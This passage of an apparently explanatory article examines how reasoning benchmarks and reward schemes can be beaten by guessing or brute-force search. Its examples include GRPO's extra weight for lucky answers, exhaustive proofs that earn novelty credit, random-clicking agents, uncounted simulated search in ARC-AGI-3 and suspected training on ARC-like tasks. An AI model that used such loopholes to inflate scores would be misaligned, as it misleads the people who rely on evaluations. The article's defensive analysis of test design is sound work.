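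Capping the number of attempts is a weaker remedy. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits attempts to 32, on the grounds that with more attempts, flawed reasoning can produce the correct answer by chance. But 32 random guesses would still solve a puzzle with 216 candidate answers 14% of the time and a four-option question almost always.

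### Whole grids or single cells

Someone who fills in a three-house, three-attribute grid at random gets the whole grid right once in 216 tries but gets a third of the cells right on average. Scoring whole grids therefore gives guessers far less credit than scoring individual cells.

Whole-puzzle scoring can also reveal differences that cell scores hide. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B with different rewards and tested them on ZebraLogic. One got 59.6% of the cells right and the other 59.9%, but the first solved only 19.3% of the puzzles and the second 54.0%. Cell scores still help show where a model goes wrong. Neither scoring method penalizes brute force, which gets every cell right if the model has room to finish.

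### Charging for wrong answers

Ordinary marking gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know," so a model loses nothing by guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four widely used benchmarks score answers this way.

A benchmark builder can discourage guessing by giving one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and deducting L points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p scores p − L(1 − p) points on average by answering, so answering scores better than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, L should be 3. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how models respond to stated scoring rules, uses this as one of its rules.

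The correction for chance is a mild version of the same rule. It gives one point for a correct answer and deducts c/(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the chance that a blind guess is correct. With three islanders there are eight candidate answers, so the deduction is 1/7 of a point and a blind guesser scores zero on average. A model that narrows the eight candidates to two and guesses between them still gains an average of 0.43 points a puzzle. The penalty has to be more than one point for that guess to lose points on average.

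Models trained with a penalty for wrong answers learn to give fewer of them. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers trained a model on knights and knaves puzzles and let it answer "I don't know". Without a penalty, 10% to 20% of its replies were wrong. With a penalty at least as large as the reward for a correct answer, fewer than 2% were. But a model can lower its error rate by declining to answer as well as by reasoning better, so a test builder should report correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

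A penalty also relies on the model to estimate its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate. If anything, this favours brute force, because checking all eight rows of a truth table establishes the answer and leaves the model no reason to decline, while a model that has made a long deduction may well be less confident.

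### Lucky answers in training

The same fault does more damage when a developer uses puzzle scores to train a model. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces whatever produced that answer, including a lucky guess or a search through eight rows.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, analysed this for a popular training method. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has a model answer each question several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If $n^+$ answers in the group are right and $n^-$ are wrong, each right answer gets a weight of

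$$\sqrt{n^-/n^+}.$$

A right answer counts for more when fewer answers in its group are right. In a group of 16 answers, each right answer has a weight of 1 if half are right, and 3.87 if only one is. This makes sense for a hard problem with an open-ended answer, where a single success probably reflects rare good reasoning. But on a question with four options, a model that guesses every time will average four right answers out of 16. A group with only one right answer has done worse than chance, yet that answer gets the largest weight.

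Guesses can make up a large share of right answers. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four options at random. It will be right 10% + 90% × 1/4 = 32.5% of the time, so more than two thirds of the answers that training reinforces will be guesses.

Wang and colleagues found that the problem also affects training sets that look open-ended. In MATH-7.5K, a standard set of about 7,500 mathematics problems, 56% have what they call bounded answers, such as a small whole number or a simple fraction. The share is 69% among the easiest problems, which a model is most likely to solve early in training, and 46% among the hardest.

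Guessing is harder than the 56% suggests. Nearly half of the bounded problems have whole-number answers from −10 to 10, and a random guess within that range is right 4.8% of the time. For most of the others, the rate is 1% or less. Wang and colleagues' figures imply an average of about one lucky answer in every four groups of 16 across the whole training set, compared with four in every group for a four-option test. Still, for a problem with a small whole-number answer, 16 random guesses include at least one correct answer 54% of the time, and a correct answer gets the maximum weight if it is the only one in its group.

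Guessing common answers works better than guessing at random. Always answering "2" would score 2.7% on this set. The ten most common answers are correct for 20.6% of the problems, and the hundred most common for about half. A model that tried each of the ten once, without reading the question, would therefore have a pass@10 of 20.6%. Wang and colleagues describe this figure as the score from picking among the ten at random, but that would score only about 2%.

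The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same weight, however rare it is, and scales the weights of the wrong answers to balance them. It raised a half-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics tests from 34.2% to 36.6%. The largest gains were on tests with few possible answers, but some of those tests are small. The 6-point gain on SAT questions appears to come from four questions out of 64. The score on MATH-500, an open-ended test, fell by three points.

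SignBalance can't distinguish a guess from a deduction. It removes the extra weight given to rare correct answers, whether they came from luck or good reasoning, but it still rewards the lucky ones. The scorer has to look at the steps to reward the reasoning itself.

### Rewarding each new deduction

Step-level grading means marking each inference in a solution as well as the final answer. Ali and colleagues use it in training. Their system, SPRING, has the model translate the clues into formal statements, then write a solution that alternates between an English sentence and a formal version of what the sentence establishes. The Z3 solver checks each formal step in several ways:

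- **Valid:** the step follows from the clues and the rules of the puzzle. (Z3 checks that the step's denial is impossible.)
- **Novel:** the step is valid, isn't just a restated clue or a consequence of the rules, and doesn't already follow from the accepted steps without the clues.
- **Contradictory:** the step can't be true together with the clues and the accepted steps.

Z3 also checks whether the steps as a whole are consistent with the final answer.

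In the puzzle about Eric, Peter and Arnold, "the milk drinker lives in house 3" is novel. So is "Eric lives in house 3", because deriving it requires the clue that Eric drinks milk. "The milk drinker does not live in house 1" would then earn nothing because an earlier step already settled it, and "Eric drinks milk" would earn nothing because it only repeats a clue.

The total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,r_{\text{proc}},$$

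where

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}},$$

$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}.$$

The first part of the score rewards a correct answer in a readable format. The second part rewards the steps, and a wrong answer halves this second part. If the translated clues contradict one another or don't give a unique answer, the model gets only the first part. Assuming that every component runs from 0 to 1, the final answer still matters most, because a correct answer scores 1.55 with ideal steps and 1.15 with consistent but uninformative steps, while a wrong answer scores at most 0.60.

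The table compares this reward with the better of two that ignored the steps. It gives the percentage of puzzles solved in full.

| Model | ZebraLogic, answer only | ZebraLogic, with steps | Knights and knaves, answer only | Knights and knaves, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 54.0 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 88.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 55.7 | 81.4 | 89.3 |
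| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 93.1 |

The novelty reward seems to account for much of the gain. Without it, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved only 61.4% of the ZebraLogic puzzles and took an average of 35 steps to solve one, compared with 22 under the full reward. That is worse than training on answers alone. Ali and colleagues suggest that a model can learn what to avoid from a penalty for contradictions, but not what to do.

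Better scores don't show that the models switched from searching to deducing. The knights and knaves puzzles have at most eight islanders, so there are at most 256 candidates to search. On ZebraLogic, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 91.5% of the Small puzzles but 20.4% of the X-Large ones, and none of the 27 puzzles with six houses and five attributes. Half the steps in its solutions are English sentences, which leaves about 11 formal steps in a solved puzzle, but its solutions averaged 3.6 novel steps over the whole test, fewer than one might expect.

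### Would an exhaustive proof lose marks?

SPRING's novelty reward does not penalize brute force. In the eight-row table for Alice, Bob and Charlie, a model can write each failed row as a formal step, such as "Alice, Bob and Charlie are not all knights". Each step counts as novel because it follows from the clues, doesn't restate any of them, and doesn't follow from the rows already rejected, so rejecting seven rows produces seven novel steps.

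The four-step deduction has only three novel steps. Its first step, that Alice and Charlie match, doesn't count because it restates Charlie's statement in formal terms. Ali and colleagues don't specify how they combine the steps into one novelty score, but the table would score higher whether they used the number of novel steps (seven against three) or the share of steps that are novel (100% against 75%).

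A model can brute-force grid puzzles in the same way. The prompt lets it join statements with "or", so it can reject a candidate solution by writing that Eric is not in house 1, or tea is not in house 2, and so on. The output limit of 8,192 tokens discourages this more than the reward does, because rejecting 215 candidates at 40 tokens each would take 8,600 tokens.

An ordinary case split can score worse than the table. If a model writes "Alice is a knight" as a formal step to refute it, Z3 marks the step as contradictory. Ali and colleagues illustrate their method with the same puzzle, with letters for names. Their solution first supposes that A is a knight, then concludes that B is a knave, a step they call valid under that assumption. That second step is contradictory by their own definitions unless the model writes it as the conditional "if A is a knight, B is a knave."

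When a puzzle has only one solution, every true statement about that solution follows from the clues. A model that has guessed the grid, or found it by search, can therefore write "Peter's hobby is gardening" as its first step. The solver will accept this step as valid and novel, even though deriving it takes five clues and the model has cited none.

A builder could close this gap by making the model name the clues and earlier steps that each step relies on. The solver would check that the step follows from those alone, and reject any step that uses more than, say, three clues. This would catch the unexplained leap about Peter but not the truth table, because one clue is enough to reject each row. To catch the table, the builder would also have to count steps, which distinguishes the two methods only on larger puzzles. On the redesigned circle of twenty islanders, the deduction takes 20 steps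 and the full table more than a million.

A grade for a written proof applies only to the proof, which a model can construct after finding the answer by search. To give an exhaustive proof less credit, a benchmark builder should score its length separately rather than mark its steps wrong.

### Checking moves instead of deductions

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) checks steps in a different sense. After any move, a program can check the board and report any broken rule and where it was broken. In Nurikabe, for example, the solver shades cells to form islands, and the program reports a 2×2 block of shaded cells as an error. The collection has 62,231 puzzles of 94 types, all from an online puzzle community, and Waugh tested 51 models on 300 of them.

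This check detects moves that break the rules, but not moves that are merely unjustified. A wrong digit in a Sudoku passes as long as it doesn't yet clash with another digit, and a lucky guess passes just as a deduction would. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the checker in their system, SymStep, can likewise accept a made-up claim if nothing accepted so far contradicts it.

Waugh tested the models in two ways. In one, a model had to give all its moves in a single reply. In the other, it could make moves, check the board, reset it and try again any number of times. Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, solved 0.3% of the 300 puzzles in a single reply and 30% of a 30-puzzle subset with repeated checking. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 20% of 84 puzzles in a single reply and 56% of the same 84 puzzles with repeated checking. The median attempt took 29 turns,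 and the longest took 1,221 turns over more than 14 hours.

Some of this improvement may come from correcting mistakes, and some from guessing and checking. The success rates can't separate the two, because a model loses no credit for checking or resetting. A model that tried every case would therefore still get full marks here as well, and the program would do the checking for it. Waugh suggests using the checker to reward individual moves in training. Rewarding moves that break no rules would encourage careful search at least as much as deduction.

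A benchmark builder who keeps control of the checker can limit how often a model uses it. If a puzzle has 216 candidates and the model may submit only three complete answers, blind guessing succeeds 1.4% of the time. Checks on partly filled boards need a limit too, since each can eliminate many candidates.

### Limits on tokens

A token limit targets brute force more directly, because listing many candidates takes more tokens than a short deduction. The limit has to be too low for the search to finish but high enough for a model to write out a deduction with its usual wordiness.

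On small puzzles, there may be no token limit that stops enumeration without also stopping most models. The models in the HyperLogic tests typically wrote more tokens per problem than it takes to enumerate a three-by-three grid. A puzzle with five houses and three attributes has 1.7 million candidates, and even an enumerator that rejects each one early would need over 17 million tokens. A limit of 100,000 tokens would rule out enumeration there, though a search with good pruning might still fit.

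A token limit also measures speed, so a model that deduces correctly but checks its work twice can fail where a terser one passes. The long-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B probably lost points on ZebraLogic this way. This problem can't be removed entirely, because any score that separates brute force from deduction has to count work somehow. The two can reach the same correct result and differ only in the work they take. But reporting accuracy at several limits avoids relying on a single cut-off and shows whether a model fails because it runs out of tokens.

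Unintended time limits can affect scores in the same way. In Waugh's single-reply test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.3% with no reasoning, 20.7% at the second-highest reasoning setting and 27.0% at the highest. But at the highest setting, 35% of requests failed before returning an answer, all after one to four hours, which suggests a time-out on the provider's servers. When a request did return an answer, the model solved the puzzle about 42% of the time.

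Token limits also depend on how providers count. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit allows different amounts of writing. When the reasoning is hidden, the builder has to rely on the provider's total and may not know whether it includes abandoned drafts or several attempts run in parallel. Effort settings can't replace a count, and a higher setting doesn't guarantee a better score. With repeated checking, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine of 30 puzzles at its default effort and seven at its maximum. If a puzzle is interactive, the builder can count the model's actions instead, as the newest ARC-AGI test does, because every action is visible even when the reasoning is hidden.

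## How the ARC-AGI tests were changed to resist brute force

The designers of the ARC-AGI tests found that brute force worked on their puzzles, measured how often, and redesigned the tests twice. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be that every object falls to the bottom.

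Brute force on ARC-AGI searches over programs rather than answers. A 10×10 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, too many to list, and the examples can check a rule but not a filled grid. A programmer first writes a library of simple operations, such as mirroring a grid or cropping it to its largest object. A computer then tries each operation alone, then every chain of two, then every chain of three. If a chain turns every example input into the right output, the computer runs it on the new grid.

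Each candidate is now a program, made by chaining operations from a library. A library of 100 operations gives 1,010,100 chains of up to three operations, which a computer can test quickly. Allowing a fourth operation adds 100 million more. A program that fits every example can still be wrong, because two programs may both fit the examples but give different answers for the new grid.

### What the 2020 contest revealed

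The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning entry solved about 20% of the 100 hidden tasks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it used brute-force search over a library of handwritten operations. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a later analysis that pooled the entries and found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one. Most of the successful entries used some form of program search, so search might be able to solve nearly half of the test, not just the fifth that a score of 20% suggests.

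The pooled figure is better at detecting tasks that brute force can solve, because each team had only its own library of operations and limited computing power. A task can look resistant because the winner's library lacks an operation that another team's library includes. Someone with more computing power could combine the libraries.

Pooling entries is much like pass@k, which overstates what a model can do alone. The overestimate is useful here because the designer wants to know what a thorough search could solve. Lucky guesses hardly affect the result, because each answer is a whole grid.

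The 49% is a rough estimate. It could be too high, because some entries may have used cleverer methods than brute force, and Chollet and colleagues don't say that anyone checked how each task was solved. It could also be too low, because a 914th team might have solved another task. A test builder without a contest can get a similar figure by writing several search programs that need little compute, giving them different libraries, and counting the puzzles that at least one of them solves.

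### Combining rules in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and changed the tasks. The designers removed every task that an entry had solved in 2020 from the sets used for scoring, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* notes in its list of changes. They also wrote new tasks that combine rules in four main ways:

- **Several rules at once:** the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.
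- **Several steps in sequence:** the position of each object depends on where the previous one went.
- **Rules that depend on context:** shapes stack up on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outline.
- **Symbols defined within the task:** a rectangle's holes show which colour to give to shapes with the same number of holes.

Combining rules lengthens the program needed to solve a puzzle, and each added operation multiplies the number of possible chains of operations. With a library of 100 operations, there are 10¹² possible six-step chains. A person who recognises each step separately doesn't have to search through these combinations.

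Harder tasks are useful only if people can still solve them. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. They also matched average human accuracy on the public and hidden sets to within one percentage point, so that a score on one would predict a score on the other.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that several systems solved on each version in May 2025. Icecuber is the winning program from 2020, and ARChitects won the 2024 contest.

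| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| ARChitects | 56.0 | 2.5 |
| o3, medium effort | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2 | 0.9 |

The old search program and every other system in the table failed almost all of the new tasks. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so the table shows that the new tasks were harder for every kind of system, but not that they were especially hard for brute force.

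A newer search program, AlexNot, did better. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It contains no neural network. It evolves programs, favours short ones that fit the examples, and uses pattern detectors to decide what to try. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time each. Its developers could see those tasks, but AlexNot was also combined with the 2025 contest winner, which had scored 24%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that AlexNot solves some hidden tasks too.

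Language models have since made program search far more effective. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents independently write and test programs for each task, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest. The winner scored 91.25% on the final hidden set, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Like the 2020 entries, Frieder's system tests programs, but a language model proposes them after studying the examples, so it can skip most of the 10¹² chains.

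Some of the brute-force work may also have moved into training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The model would then have trained on tasks close to most of the hidden ones. The foundation believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This shows that the model had learned ARC's format, but not how many practice tasks it had seen.

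### Random clicking wins a contest

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64×64 grid and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

Games can also be brute-forced by trying actions until a level ends. The foundation ran a 30-day preview contest in the summer of 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones for scoring. The winner, StochasticGoose from the research company Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to learn which actions change the screen, then tried those more often. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times with no result before it learned which objects respond to clicks.

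Scoring in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) already depended heavily on efficiency. StochasticGoose completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions and scored 12.58%. Another entry completed 12 levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%, slightly less than the 3.70% scored by an entry that often crashed and completed only one level, with 79 actions.

The organisers concluded that some of the games were too easy to beat by random search, and that a few needed no reasoning. For the full test, they added automatic checks. One program plays at random for up to a million steps and must not beat any level after the first. Another maps the states a player can reach and estimates the chance that random play wins. The designers accept a level only if that chance is at most 1 in 10,000. They are more lenient with first levels, which serve as tutorials. In one public game, random play beats the first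 level one time in 355.

These checks catch blind search, but StochasticGoose, the preview winner, learned to avoid useless clicks. An agent that does this may beat a level far more often than 1 time in 10,000. A test builder who copies these checks should also run a simple learning agent like StochasticGoose on every new game.

### Charging for every move

The scoring rule is a second defence. It compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. The score for a completed level is

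$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows:

| Actions by the agent | Level score |
|---|---|
| 9 | 115% (123% without the cap) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Without the square, an agent that took ten times as many actions as a person would still get 10%. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating a game. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give a maximum of 115%.)

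Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it takes. The final result is the average over all games.

The scoring rule favours understanding part of a game over finishing all of it by brute force. In a five-level game, an agent that finishes every level but takes ten times the baseline number of actions on each scores 1%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

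Very different performances can get nearly the same score. Finishing every level with four times the baseline number of actions gives 6.3%, while finishing only the tutorial at the baseline gives 6.7%. Test builders who use this kind of scoring should also report the number of levels completed.

To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. Players have to complete the levels in order, so an agent stopped on the second level of five also loses its chance at the last three, which carry 80% of the weight. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because the agent would have earned at most 4% on the level where it was stopped, but that figure doesn't account for the later levels.

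### Who sets the human baseline

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its baseline was the second-best of ten people playing a game for the first time, and no level could score more than 100%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. Critics objected that this compared models with unusually good players instead of ordinary ones. They also pointed out that squaring the ratio made the models look worse, and that the score didn't show how many levels they had finished.

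In April, the foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level (the slower of the middle two if the number is even) and raised the cap to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives different reasons from the critics'. In at least one level, an early blind choice could prevent a player from matching the best result, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. Under the old cap, a player far ahead on every level but one could still score below 100%. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

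The new baseline includes only players who completed the level, so it still doesn't represent the average person. In one public game, 2 of 14 players reached the end, so the slower of the two would set the baseline for the last level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

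The choice of baseline strongly affects how models compare with people, but it has very little effect on how well the test resists brute force. Doubling the baseline from 10 actions to 20 quadruples the score of an agent that needs 1,000 actions, but only from 0.01% to 0.04%.

### Search that costs nothing

The score counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model. It therefore penalizes trial and error in the game but not a search the model runs beforehand.

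A hypothetical level has four possible moves at each turn and a solution 15 moves long, so there are 4¹⁵, or about a billion, sequences of that length. Trying them all in the game would be hopeless. But an agent could spend 20 actions learning the rules, then write a program that imitates the game and tries every sequence. A fast program could finish in seconds or minutes. The agent would then play the 15 winning moves, for a total of 35 actions. If the baseline is 40, it would get the maximum score.

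In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a system that works broadly this way. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember and use.) The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against the moves it has already made, and uses it to plan its next moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the system scored 99% on the 25 public games. Opus 4.8 played every game, Fable 5 replayed those that scored below 80, and the better score counted.

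The foundation doesn't use public games for official scores, because anyone can prepare for them. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also found that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

An agent that searches inside its own copy of the game still has to do some reasoning, because it must discover the rules from a small number of moves, and a plan based on wrong rules will usually fail. But you can't tell from the score whether an agent that knows the rules worked out the solution or tried every sequence. To find out, a builder would have to log the agent's programs and count the moves they simulate.

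### Astra and the two test setups

No model scored above 1% at launch. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the hidden games, and Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%. OpenAI objected that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

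Across the two runs, the same model needed more actions to get as far when it had to work out the game afresh each turn. A low score for inefficient play therefore isn't proof of brute force, because an agent can also waste moves when it has forgotten what it learned.

The foundation now reports results from two setups. The standard one is the same for every model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own features to preserve hidden reasoning and condense long histories. According to The Decoder, Chollet acknowledged that different settings make models harder to compare but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. The table gives each model's best reported score on the hidden games.

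| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Only scores in the same column can be compared. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

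With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models could finish the games, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People still use fewer actions than brute-force agents. Frontier models tend either to fail to infer how a game works or, once they have inferred it, to play about as efficiently as people.

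The model finished most levels in fewer moves than the median player, so it can't have used the method that won the preview, which was to click at random until something happened. Its notes also recorded objects, rules and plans in shorthand. One entry listed which of the game's mechanisms to extend or retract, in order.

In a separate test with a sandbox for running code, GPT-6 Astra built its own tools for each game, including search algorithms. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. Another program compared the model's predictions with what happened on the screen. The model was combining uncounted search with careful learning of the rules. But the setup was different, so this test doesn't show how the model got 62.7% or 99.9%. The foundation supplies no tools in its standard setup, though it can't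 see whether a provider uses any behind the provider's own interface.

Changing the reasoning effort doesn't settle the question either. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", but that run cost $23,457, compared with $17,332 at maximum effort. The model was evidently still doing plenty of work, so the result doesn't rule out a long search before each move. The published figures don't show how much of that work was reasoning in its visible replies. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the model's use of explicit symbolic descriptions but says little is known about how the system works or how robust this ability is.

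The cost is the closest thing to a published measure of uncounted work. The hidden set has 55 games, so the run at maximum effort cost about $315 a game. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But the model's bill also covers reading a new 64×64 grid after every move, so it gives only a loose upper limit on the cost of search.
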